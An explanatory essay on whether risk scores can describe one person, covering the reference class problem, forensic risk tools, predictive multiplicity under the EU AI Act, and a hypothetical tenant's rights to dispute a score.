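One person's risk can be hard to determine even with plenty of data. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his other exams, and 40% of the other students fail this one. Someone who knew only Karl's results could reasonably put his risk of failing at 10%, and someone who knew only the exam's results could reasonably put it at 40%. Combining the two figures takes advanced mathematics and the assumption that nothing else distinguishes the students or the exams.

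Alan Hájek's paper *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) argues that most theories of probability face a version of this difficulty, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. Hájek separates the metaphysical question of which probability is really Ana's from the epistemological question of which one to rely on. He thinks the metaphysical question disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. Ana's probability of default given her score can differ from her probability given her job without contradiction, because the two are conditional on different facts. The epistemological question remains, because a landlord with one flat to let still has to choose which probability to use.

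### Does Ana have a risk of her own?

Some philosophers think that Ana does have a risk of her own. Karl Popper held that a probability can be a physical tendency, or propensity, of a particular situation. Arsenic has a tendency to kill people who eat it, even if nobody does, and a coin about to be tossed has some tendency to land heads. On this view, Ana might have a real 35% chance of default, and the company's 50% would be a bad estimate of it. Justice Wagner's remark in *Ewert*, that a result is accurate if it corresponds to the person's risk, is easy to read this way.

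A duty to report Ana's real chance would be the strongest kind of accuracy duty, but nobody could show that a company had met it or broken it. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, give the reason. Imagine two populations of offenders. In one, everybody has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. Pick two people at random from either population and follow them:

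| Reoffenders among the two | Everyone has a 60% chance | 60% are certain to, 40% certain not to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| One | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% |
| None | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |

The columns would also match for two thousand people. No amount of data can distinguish the populations as long as each person's outcome occurs only once. The 100 defaults in Ana's group could likewise have come from 200 people who each had a 50% chance of defaulting, or from 100 people who were bound to default and 100 who were bound to pay.

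Recurring events are different because a person's own history can be evidence of their risk. Imrey and Dawid point out that a doctor can estimate a patient's risk of migraines or seizures from how often that patient has had them. Similarly, rent is due every month, so if Ana paid late in six of the last sixty months, that is evidence of her own rate of late payment. That rate carries over to next year only if her circumstances stay much the same, and the event landlords fear most, a default that ends the tenancy, may never have happened to her.

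Others think a probability describes a person's state of belief, which can be measured by the odds at which that person would bet. A group's rate is then the right probability for one of its members if the person judging knows of no relevant difference between that member and the rest, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A landlord who learns that Ana is a nurse may no longer regard her as exchangeable with the others who have her score, so he and the company can hold different probabilities without either being mistaken.

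On this view, any honest belief would seem to satisfy a duty of accuracy. Dawid, who leans towards the view, avoids that result by testing many forecasts together. If he had to say how likely a prisoner called Cain was to commit a violent act on parole, he would consider everything he knew about Cain and about others, and state the odds at which he would bet. Other people could then compare his past forecasts with what happened, and ignore him if the forecasts had done badly. He would not let anyone measure his forecast for Cain against objective individual risks because, he writes, "there are no such things".

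Ignoring information that one has is still a mistake on this view. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes how a white woman at a Washington club handed the historian John Hope Franklin, a member, her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so a guess based only on his race could have been statistically reasonable. But the attendants all wore uniforms, and she could see that he didn't. Her estimate was bad because she ignored this, whether or not there was a true probability that Franklin was an attendant.

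Not everyone accepts that treating probabilities as degrees of belief solves the reference class problem. Jonathan Fuller wants doctors to treat a patient's probability this way, but Devanesan (2023) replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that Fuller has misidentified the real issue.

Höltgen thinks probabilities are products of methods. A probability exists only once someone has chosen which facts about a case to consider and a rule that turns those facts into a number. His example is the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure appears to have come from a testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by the age of 70 for women with a mutation in either of two genes. Dawid asks whether Jolie was right to call this her own risk. Höltgen thinks she was, provided one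 accepts that her risk, like every probability, depends on a model.

Höltgen therefore thinks the reference class problem is not really a problem. He thinks people should choose a method whose predictions match the outcomes in the sets of cases they care about. He also gives a reason to expect a good record to continue. If a method's predictions were 20 points too high on average across a large population, fewer than one in 200 random samples of 500 people would show an error below five points. A company that tests its model on 500 people drawn at random from its applicants is thus unlikely to miss an error that large.

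The resulting duty concerns the method, which suits the landlord better than Ana because he lets many flats and cares about the total number of defaults, while she is applying for one flat. Höltgen concedes that calibration is a lot to hope for when someone faces only a few serious decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, and that a method's good record may then give only a small reason to trust a single prediction.

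Dawid examines the strictest available test of a forecasting method. A forecaster must be right on average within every subset of cases that anybody could pick out using the information the forecaster had. He shows that if two forecasters with the same information both pass this test over an endless series of cases, their forecasts must eventually agree. He calls this remarkable because it derives individual probabilities from group frequencies alone. But the result holds only in the long run, so the test can't determine Ana's number. A company could change her 50% to 90% and still pass, because altering any finite number of forecasts doesn't affect whether it passes. No procedure guarantees that a forecaster will pass, either.

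The most sceptical view is that only groups have probabilities. Zaia and Bloom (2017), in *Undue Risk to Society*, an article on *Ewert* written before the Supreme Court's ruling, say that the results of such tools describe "the flock of geese" rather than any one goose. Imrey and Dawid similarly call a figure like Ana's an *individualized* risk, the rate in a group chosen to resemble her, and reserve *individual* risk for whatever is peculiar to one person. They blame much of the confusion on phrases such as "her risk", which attribute to one person a number that came from other people's behaviour.

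On the sceptical view, "Ana's risk is 50%" is at best shorthand for "half of the people with Ana's score default". A duty of accuracy can apply to that statement about the group. The Munich appeal court took much the same view when it described a score as the share of payment problems among comparable people.

### Margins of error for one person

Forensic psychologists have argued about whether statistics can at least put limits on an individual's risk. In 2007 Stephen Hart and his colleagues Michie and Cooke examined two of the tools used on Ewert, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Static-99, and concluded that the margins of error for individuals were so wide that the results were "virtually meaningless". Hart later testified for Ewert.

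The researchers who built the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide had followed 618 people and sorted them into nine categories by score. Hart and his colleagues began with a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for each category's rate of reoffending. This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. They used a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

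$$\frac{\hat\theta + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the share of the category who reoffended, $n$ is the number of people in it and $z$ is 1.96. Then they used the formula again with the same share but with $n = 1$, and took the result as the margin of error for one person in the category. These are three of the nine categories:

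| Category | People | Reoffended | Interval for the group | Interval for one person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 71 | 8% | 4–17% | 0–82% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| 8 | 29 | 76% | 58–88% | 12–99% |

The intervals for one person were 79 to 89 percentage points wide and overlapped almost completely. By this method, Ana's 50% would have a range of 43% to 57% for the 200 people in her group and 5% to 95% for Ana herself. If the range for Ana were meaningful, no company could honestly sell the score.

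Hart and his colleagues explained the method with a card game in which the player loses if the dealer turns over a diamond and wins otherwise. Over 10,000 deals, the player can expect to win between 74% and 76% of the time. For a single deal, the method gives a range of 12% to 99%. But the player knows that the chance of winning a single deal is exactly 75%, since 39 of the 52 cards win. Dawid observes that the success rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%, which a range of 12% to 99% does not usefully describe.

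Hanson and Howard replied in 2010 that an interval for a yes-or-no event in one person is uninformative by definition. The person will either reoffend or not, so whenever the probability lies between 5% and 95%, the range that covers 95% of the possible outcomes runs from 0 to 1. They imagined a test that sorted offenders with certainty into those with a 94% chance of reoffending and those with a 6% chance. Such a test would transform the prison system, yet the intervals for any two individuals would still overlap completely. (Both sides had a stake. Hanson helped design the Static-99, and Hart co-wrote a competing guide that leaves more to the assessor's judgment.)

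Imrey and Dawid criticized the calculation itself. Putting $n = 1$ and a rate of 13% into the formula implies a sample of one person in which 0.13 people reoffended, which is impossible. The formula is also unreliable for tiny samples. If the true risk is 20%, a "95%" interval from one real observation contains it only 80% of the time. Their main objection is that the formula estimates the group's rate, not one person's risk, whatever the value of $n$. A small $n$ only makes that estimate worse. An interval for one person's own risk would require repeated outcomes from that person or an assumption about how much risk varies within the group, and Hart and his colleagues had neither.

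In *Authors' reply* (2007), Hart, Michie and Cooke wrote that they would "plead guilty" to an improvised procedure, but that the designers of the tools had not used methods that would allow a better one. In 2013, Hart and Cooke used a standard technique, logistic regression, on 90 men convicted of sexual offences, and the intervals were again wide. Imrey and Dawid replied that these were intervals for the group of people with a given score, and that they were wide because only 16 of the 90 men had reoffended. With more men, the intervals would have been narrower. For example, a rate of 13% among 100,000 offenders has an interval of 12.8% to 13.2%.

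The critics are right about the mathematics. The intervals for individuals don't measure anything, and a court should give them no weight. The original argument's remaining point is that a well-measured group rate leaves one person's outcome open, which a reader who is told "50%" already knows. Imrey and Dawid add that if courts insisted on tight limits for each unique individual, they would also have to give up every other way of assessing risk, including a psychiatrist's opinion.

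Imrey and Dawid take no position on whether courts should use risk assessment tools, but they list fairer grounds for doubting them, such as small samples, changing crime rates, use in communities where the tools haven't been tested, built-in discrimination and the possibility that two tools will classify the same person differently. The last is the most troubling for the individual. The heart specialist Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reports that valid methods can give the same patient very different risks, and argues that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the members of a population. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) take up the same question for health AI in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*.

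### The gatecrasher

Even a probability that nobody disputes may not be enough for a finding about a person. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen showed this in 1977 with an imaginary rodeo. A thousand people watch it, but only 499 have paid and the rest climbed over the fence. The organiser sues one spectator for the price of a ticket and has no other evidence about him. Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not, and the probability that this man did not pay is 50.1%. Few people think he should lose. If he should, so should everyone else in the crowd, including the 499 who paid.

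The 50.1% figure is perfectly calibrated when applied to all 1,000 spectators, and it takes account of all the available evidence. Holding every spectator liable would produce 499 mistakes, compared with 501 if none were held liable. The objection to the organiser's claim must therefore rest on something other than accuracy.

Lawyers and philosophers who want individual evidence have offered better reasons. Suppose a witness testifies that she saw the man climb the fence. If he had bought a ticket, she probably would not have said so. But the proportion of gatecrashers would have been practically the same whatever he did. A rule that made him liable on the proportion alone would also weaken his reason to buy a ticket, since he could be sued either way.

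The standard reply, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer has defended at length, is that all evidence generalises. A court believes the witness because people with good eyesight and no grudge are usually right about what they see. If such witnesses are right 80% of the time, her testimony raises the probability from 50.1% to about 80%:

$$\frac{0.501 \times 0.8}{0.501 \times 0.8 + 0.499 \times 0.2} \approx 0.80$$

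The 80% is also a rate in a reference class, and it would change if one counted only witnesses at that distance or in that light. The reply is correct that both kinds of evidence rest on generalisations, but only the witness's statement depends on what this man did.

American courts faced a similar problem in the case of Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught at Kennedy Airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. He appeared to have made eight such trips. As Chang and colleagues recount, his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled, so a government statistician estimated it from other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between September 1990 and December 1991. Chang and colleagues point out that the statistician could have used smugglers caught anywhere, or toll collectors, since that was Shonubi's job. In 1997 the Second Circuit rejected a sentence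 that relied on such estimates, because the court required specific evidence of what Shonubi himself had carried on the earlier trips.

Shonubi's earlier trips and the spectator's entry to the rodeo were past events, which could have left traces such as a ticket stub or a witness. A default by Ana next year could not have left any yet, so requiring individual evidence in the courts' sense would rule out every prediction about her. It makes more sense to require only that a score depend mainly on things Ana did. Her late payments would not be in the file if she had paid on time, whereas the default rate in her neighbourhood would be the same however she behaved. This is a requirement of fairness rather than accuracy, because a neighbourhood's default rate may well help to predict default, and a score that uses it can be as well calibrated as one that doesn't.

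The accuracy duty does apply if somebody turns the probability into a finding. A record that the spectator did not pay would be unsupported, even though 501 of the 1,000 people in the crowd did not pay. Likewise, a 50% probability of default does not entitle the company to record Ana as a defaulter.

### "Information concerning the individual"

The FCRA's accuracy duty covers "information concerning the individual about whom the report relates". A company could argue that Ana's 50% falls outside these words because it describes 200 applicants rather than her. That would be a strange defence, because the company sells the figure under her name. Ana could argue that the words require the company to report her own risk, whatever other people did. No court could apply that reading, because no evidence would show what her own risk was.

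One workable reading of the score is that Ana belongs to a certain class and that the class has a certain default rate. This is a claim about her because it puts her in the class, and either part can be wrong. She would be in the wrong class if another woman's eviction suit were attributed to her, and the stated rate would be wrong if the class's actual default rate were 30%.

The case is harder when the company leaves out information it holds. Suppose it knows that Ana is a nurse and has since scored enough nurses with bad records to see that about 30% of them default. It then has a reliable rate for a narrower class, and giving her 50% without mentioning that rate would be materially misleading. If it has never collected data on occupations, or has data on only four such nurses, 50% is the best it can do. This turns Reichenbach's advice into a legal standard, where how specific the class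 should be depends on the company's own data.

The standard shouldn't push companies towards ever narrower classes, because a rate based on a handful of people is unreliable. Dawid describes the same trade-off for parole and suggests that a statute could list the characteristics an assessment should consider. A prisoner could then appeal on the ground that the list left out something relevant to his case, but he would need a good argument. Tenant scoring has no such list, so the company chooses the characteristics.

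The report should name the reference class, because the choice of class affects the number. Dawid describes a survey that asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Some thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. Forecasters usually mean that it rains the next day in three out of ten cases when the weather is like today's. A landlord could just as easily misread Ana's 50%. The report would be harder to misread if it read "Of 100 applicants with payment and court records like Ana's, about 50 default within a year." That statement is true whichever view of individual probability one holds. The model determines what "like" means, so another company that compared applicants differently could truthfully write "about 20".

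## Equally accurate models that disagree about the same person

Suppose a rival company scores the same 1,000 applicants with its own model D. Like model B, it puts 500 people at 5%, 300 at 25% and 200 at 50%, and the default rate in each group matches the prediction. Both models classify 80% of applicants correctly at a 50% cut-off. Both also have an AUC of 0.78 and a Brier score of 0.13, but model D gives Ana a 5% chance of default.

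Predictive multiplicity is the existence of several models with similar overall performance that give the same person different predictions. Here the two models agree about 920 applicants and disagree about 80:

| Model B | Model D | Applicants | Defaulted | Default rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 460 | 15 | 3% |
| 25% | 25% | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 160 | 90 | 56% |
| 50% | 5% | 40 | 10 | 25% |
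| 5% | 50% | 40 | 10 | 25% |

Ana is one of the 40 people in the fourth row. A landlord who refuses anyone who scores above 25% would turn her away if he used the first company's scores and accept her if he used the second's. A court that compared the two models on any of the usual measures would find them equally accurate.

### Why imperfect prediction leaves room for rivals

Yes-or-no models that make no mistakes must all give the same answers, but two models that make the same number of mistakes can be wrong about different people. Two yes-or-no models disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so if each makes 200 mistakes, they could disagree about as many as 400 people. With a 50% cut-off, models B and D are each wrong about 200 of the 1,000 applicants, but 160 of those applicants are the same, so the models disagree about only 80.

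Developers choose the training data, the facts to include, the type of model and its settings, and a different choice at any point can produce an equally accurate model that makes different predictions for some people. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, stress that this does not mean the developer did bad work. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

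Equally accurate models disagree more about some people than about others. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, trained up to 20 models on each of nine credit-risk datasets and kept those with an AUC within 5% of the best. When the models were more than 90% confident about a person, they almost never disagreed. Near the 50% cut-off, between 50% and 80% of the other models disagreed with the best one. On average, 13.8% of the other models disagreed with the best one about people who had the rarer outcome (usually default), compared with 6.2% for everyone else.

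### Accuracy under the AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system, and some on the deployer, which uses it. In Ana's case these are the scoring company and the landlord. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan among the high-risk uses. A score that predicts unpaid rent is probably similar enough to qualify.

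Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act does not define accuracy. When the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write technical standards for the Act, it said that accuracy means a system's capability to perform the task its developers designed it for. It added that this "should not be confused with 'statistical accuracy'", which is only one possible measure. A provider therefore can't assume that a high share of correct predictions is enough.

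Annex IV also requires the technical file that a provider keeps for the authorities to state the system's overall accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends it to be used. Article 13 requires the instructions for deployers to give the level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific persons or groups.

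These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists delays to the technical standards as one reason for the change.

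Providers want the standards because the authorities presume that a system built to them complies with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They then adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to finish by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). By late October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The accuracy standard is still a draft, and nobody can yet say whether it will mention individuals. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as terminology, requirements and guidance for every sector, so it may let the company choose the measure for tenant scores.

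### The conflict ratio

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act already requires providers to look at individuals, because Article 13 and Annex IV mention specific persons. They say that if many equally good models contradict each other about one applicant, models of that kind can't make a reliable prediction about her, however well they do overall. A provider should therefore measure the disagreement for each person and tell the deployer.

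To do this, the provider trains many models of one type and finds the best. It then keeps every model whose share of correct calls is within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best one's. This collection, called the Rashomon set, is written $\mathcal{R}$. For a person $x$, let $n_1$ be the number of models in the set that predict the event and $n_0$ the number that do not. The conflict ratio is

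$$c(x) = \frac{\min\{n_1,\, n_0\}}{|\mathcal{R}|}$$

The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. Suppose the company that scores Ana keeps 200 models, of which 130 classify her as a defaulter and 70 as a payer. Her conflict ratio is 70/200 = 0.35. If only 4 of the 200 models classify a second applicant as a defaulter, his ratio is 0.02. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that landlords and other deployers not rely on the system alone when the ratio is high, and concede that this goes beyond what the Act now requires of deployers.

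A company can never train every possible model, so they tested how well a limited number would do. They first invented data for which they knew the right answer. Half of the cases were easy to predict and the other half were coin tosses, so the true conflict ratios were 0 and 0.5. They tried four ways of producing models:

- 10,000 models, all trained on the same 8,000 cases and differing only in settings such as the depth of the decision tree
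- 200 models, each trained on 800 cases drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the 8,000
- 10,000 models trained in that same way
- 10,000 models, each trained on 8,000 entirely new cases

The models that shared their training data made similar predictions even on the coin tosses, so comparing them badly underestimated the conflict. The models trained on new cases recovered the true ratios. Randomly redrawing the data came close to those ratios with only 200 models, which is useful because any company can redraw its own data but few can collect thousands of new datasets.

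They then used US census survey data on about 1.7 million Californians to predict whether a person had a job. They trained 253 decision trees in each of six ways, and the best tree was correct for 77.6% of people. Retraining on the same data revealed the fewest people with conflicting predictions. Redrawing the data, adding small random errors to it and collecting new samples all revealed more, and gave similar ratios for the same individuals. Randomly leaving out one of the 13 facts about each person worked less well.

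The true ratios are unknown for real data, but for small decision trees a computer can list every model within the tolerance. Frohnapfel and colleagues did this for a dataset on reoffending and found more than two million models. For 52% of the people, at least one model contradicted the others. With only 500 models trained in the ordinary way, the figure was 48%. A ratio above zero therefore proves that models conflict, but a company may get a ratio of zero only because it did not train enough different models.

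### Named people or kinds of people?

The legal argument is weakest in its reading of "specific persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues take the words to mean individuals, and leave out "or groups of persons" when they quote the two provisions. The full phrase still gives them some support, since "specific persons" would add nothing if it meant only groups.

But a provider writes the technical file and the instructions before it sells the system, when it does not know who will apply for a flat. It also can't measure accuracy for a named person from one outcome. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and propose that the provider supply a tool the deployer can run on each applicant, but the Act requires information and does not mention such a tool. A more modest reading would still give "specific persons" a meaning of its own. Some systems are built for one known person, such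 as a speech recogniser trained on a single patient's voice, and the provider can measure accuracy for that person over many sentences.

For a tenant score, the better reading of Article 13 is that the provider must report accuracy for kinds of people, such as applicants with short credit histories. The article could still cover the conflict ratio, because it also requires the provider to describe the system's "limitations of performance". If equally good models contradict each other for a fifth of applicants, a landlord would want to know that before buying the score.

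### Instability and error

A high conflict ratio is evidence that retraining the model would change the prediction, not that the prediction is wrong. A low ratio should not reassure Ana, because if a company trained all 200 of its models on data from suburban families, the models may all make the same wrong prediction about her.

The coin tosses in the invented data show the opposite problem. Half of those cases had the event, so a model that reported 50% for each would have been perfectly calibrated. Their conflict ratio was 0.5 only because the researchers forced each model to answer yes or no. When a company reports probabilities, the probability already includes much of what the ratio measures, since a landlord who reads "50%" knows the case could go either way. Cavus's finding that models disagree most near the cut-off fits this explanation.

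The conflict ratio also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, two models that give Ana 49% and 51% conflict, but two that give her 5% and 45% do not. If a landlord's cut-off is 25%, only the second pair conflicts. A company that reports conflict ratios should therefore calculate them at the landlord's cut-off, or report the range of probabilities that its models give.

The main experiments counted a model as comparable with the best one if its accuracy was within 10 percentage points, which is too loose a tolerance for calling models equally accurate. In the census experiment, a model that was correct for 67.6% of people still qualified. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right about 53% of the time, so such a model had lost two-fifths of the best model's advantage over guessing. Two models whose accuracy differs by 10 points must disagree about at least 10% of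 people, and the better model is usually right when they disagree. Their disagreement is therefore a reason to use the better model and gives little reason to doubt it.

Some tolerance is necessary because chance affects test results. With 7,000 test cases, it can move a model's share of correct predictions by about one percentage point in either direction, so a tolerance of one or two points would be easier to defend. Frohnapfel and colleagues used two points when they repeated the census experiment with other types of model, and again found more conflict when they varied the training data. The objection therefore doesn't undermine their advice on how to search for rival models. But a company could make the share of people with conflicting predictions look larger or smaller by changing the tolerance, which is a good reason for a technical standard to set it.

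### Using one model to correct the other

The conflict ratio gives a landlord reason to be careful about Ana but does not help him choose between 50% and 5%. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) shows that data can often settle such a disagreement. If two models disagree about many people, those people form a reference class large enough to check, and their outcomes must contradict at least one of the models.

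Their procedure goes as follows:

1. Decide how large a gap counts as a disagreement and what share of people may remain in disagreement at the end.
2. Find everyone for whom the models differ by more than that gap, and separate the people to whom model B gives the higher figure from those to whom model D does.
3. In each of these two sets, compare the actual default rate with the average prediction of each model.
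4. Find the largest error, counting both its size and the number of people it affects, and shift that model's predictions for that set by the amount of the error.
5. Repeat until the share of people in disagreement is small enough.

Step 3 always finds an error because each set has only one actual default rate. If the two models' average predictions for a set are 20 points apart, that rate must be at least 10 points away from one of them. If the models differ by more than 20 points on a tenth of all applicants, one of the two sets contains at least 5% of applicants, and one of the models is off by at least 10 points on average there. The correction is the same one used to calibrate a model for many groups, except that the group is the set where the models disagree.

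For models B and D, let a gap of more than 10 points count as a disagreement, and let the procedure stop when fewer than 1% of applicants are left. The 40 people in Ana's set have a default rate of 25%, so model B's 50% is 25 points too high and model D's 5% is 20 points too low. The other 40 are the mirror image. The procedure takes four rounds:

| Round | Repair | For whom | Brier score after the repair |
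| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Model B from 50% to 25% | Ana's 40 | Model B: 0.1275 |
| 2 | Model D from 50% to 25% | The other 40 | Model D: 0.1275 |
| 3 | Model D from 5% to 25% | Ana's 40 | Model D: 0.1259 |
| 4 | Model B from 5% to 25% | The other 40 | Model B: 0.1259 |

Both models now give Ana 25%, and both are more accurate than before. A landlord whose limit is 25% no longer has a reason to refuse her. (The repairs take some people out of the 5% and 50% groups, and the people left there default at 3% and 56%, so each company should recalibrate afterwards.)

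Roth and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, since the Brier scores can't keep falling. If $\alpha$ is the share of people who may remain in disagreement and $\varepsilon$ is now the gap that counts as one, the number of rounds is at most

$$(\text{Brier}_1 + \text{Brier}_2) \times \frac{16}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}$$

For models B and D this limit is 41,600 rounds, so the guarantee is far more cautious than this example needs.

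Roth and colleagues reconcile their result with the many studies that find lasting disagreement between equally good models by noting that those studies look for the best model of a fixed type, such as a decision tree of limited depth. The repaired model need not belong to that type. Frohnapfel and colleagues likewise keep to one type of model at a time. The conflicts they find are therefore real for a company that trains its model in the usual way and stops there, but many would disappear if it used its rival models to correct each other.

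The procedure needs outcomes that neither company used to build its model. In the example 40 people are enough, since 10 defaults among 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 40%, which excludes both 5% and 50%. The general guarantee requires far more, because it must hold for any two models and through every round. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, the number of outcomes is about

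$$\frac{1}{\alpha^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

to bring the models within $\varepsilon$ of each other for all but about $2\alpha$ of the population. For a gap of 10 points and 90% of applicants, that comes to 800,000 outcomes, while measuring the default rate in a single group that makes up 5% of applicants would take about 2,000 on the same rough scale. Roth and colleagues call the requirement remarkably small because it does not grow with the complexity of the models. A national credit bureau could meet it, but a company that scores a few thousand tenants a year could not, and would have to settle for repairing the disagreements that it has enough outcomes to check.

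### What is left for one person

Roth and colleagues are clear that their procedure guarantees agreement and not truth. Ana's 25% is the default rate of 40 people about whom two particular models disagreed. If a third company knew that she was a nurse, its model might disagree with both of the others, and the procedure would start again. (They also describe a way to reuse one set of outcomes for a very large number of such challenges.)

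The models will also still disagree about some people at the end. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey. Two models agree to within one point about 99% of people, and he is in the other 1%. Roth and colleagues can say nothing about his true probability, but they can guarantee that few people are in his position. It is therefore practical for an organisation to treat these people differently, by sending their cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is more favourable to the person.

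The second suggestion is generous, but it belongs in the landlord's decision rather than the company's report. Before the repairs, the more favourable figure for Ana's set of 40 people was 5%, although a quarter of them defaulted. A company that reported 5% for all of them would be giving landlords a false figure. A landlord who receives an accurate figure can still give applicants the benefit of the doubt.

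Even a small remaining gap can matter near a limit. If two reconciled models give an applicant scores of 24% and 26%, they agree for statistical purposes, but a landlord who refuses anyone above 25% would accept him on the first score and refuse him on the second. The fixed limit causes that difference, and a landlord who instead asked for a reference from everyone between 20% and 30% would mostly avoid it.

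### Does it change the decision?

Whether the choice of model affects people also depends on how much attention decision-makers give the score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions round. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests and wanted a score to help its staff decide which applications to read first.

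The researchers built two models of the same type, using the same kinds of information, to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. They trained one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models performed similarly, with AUCs of 0.869 and 0.878 on earlier applications. Staff saw a score from 1 to 10, where 10 marked the tenth of applicants most likely to be admitted. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to display, and staff did not know which model it came from.

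The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of the applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about one and a half points on the ten-point scale. Among the 14,305 applicants with different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the effect. The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores. For gaps of three to five points, the few statistically significant results had opposite signs.

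The finding is weaker than it looks because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants. Lee and colleagues say they can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. For someone with a 4% chance of admission, one point would raise that chance by a quarter, and even the measured 0.42 points would raise it by a tenth. The experiment is good evidence that staff did not simply follow the score, but it cannot show that the choice of model made no difference to anybody.

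Lee and colleagues also could not tell whether the staff ignored the score or took it seriously but discounted small differences. The staff were experienced, they read essays and recommendation letters as well, and the university used no cut-off at any stage. By contrast, if a landlord receives one number and refuses everyone above 25%, the choice between model B and model D decides whether Ana gets the flat.

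## Disputing a prediction

Suppose the landlord refuses Ana because of her 50%. American law requires him to tell her that a report contributed to the refusal, which company supplied it, and that she can get a free copy and dispute its contents. Her next request should depend on whether the fault is in her records, the model, or the way the report states the result.

### The eviction suit

The other woman's eviction suit is the easiest error to fix. If Ana disputes it under the FCRA, the company must reinvestigate at its own expense within thirty days and delete the suit unless it can verify that the suit is hers. Under the GDPR, the company normally has a month to answer, and Ana can demand that it stop using the disputed entry while it checks.

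Deleting the entry doesn't change the score the landlord already has. Ana also needs a new score calculated without the suit, and somebody has to send it to him. The GDPR requires the company to tell everyone who received the wrong data about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The FCRA requires the company to notify recipients from the past six months (two years for employers), but only those Ana names.

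Neither law explicitly requires the company to recalculate the score. But if it keeps selling the 50% figure after deleting the lawsuit, its own model no longer produces that figure for her, and a court could treat it as an ordinary inaccuracy. The Landshut court refused a man a new score, but his old one was based on true entries.

Ana's right to dispute the score itself under the FCRA is less clear. The Act defines a file as the information an agency has recorded and retained. A company that calculates a score when a landlord asks for it and keeps no copy could argue that the file contains no score to reinvestigate.

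### Evidence about the model

If her records are correct, Ana should ask for evidence that the company tested its model on people like her. American law gives her almost no way to get it, and the FCRA exempts even the score from disclosure. Congress later made an exception for borrowers, who can obtain a credit score and the main factors that lowered it. But the Act defines a credit score by its use in making or arranging loans, so a tenant score probably doesn't qualify. Ana may therefore be able to check her full payment history but not see the 50% prediction.

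Europeans can find out more, thanks to two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The first, in December 2023, concerned a German woman whom a lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA provided her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it refused to say which facts it counted or how heavily, because it considered them trade secrets. Her right to more information depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. It was unclear whether SCHUFA had made such a decision, because the lender had refused the loan.

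The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that borrowers would otherwise have no protection, since lenders don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it to borrowers. A person scored in this way can give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human to review the case. The Court also read the GDPR's preamble as requiring the company to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and to minimise the risk of errors.

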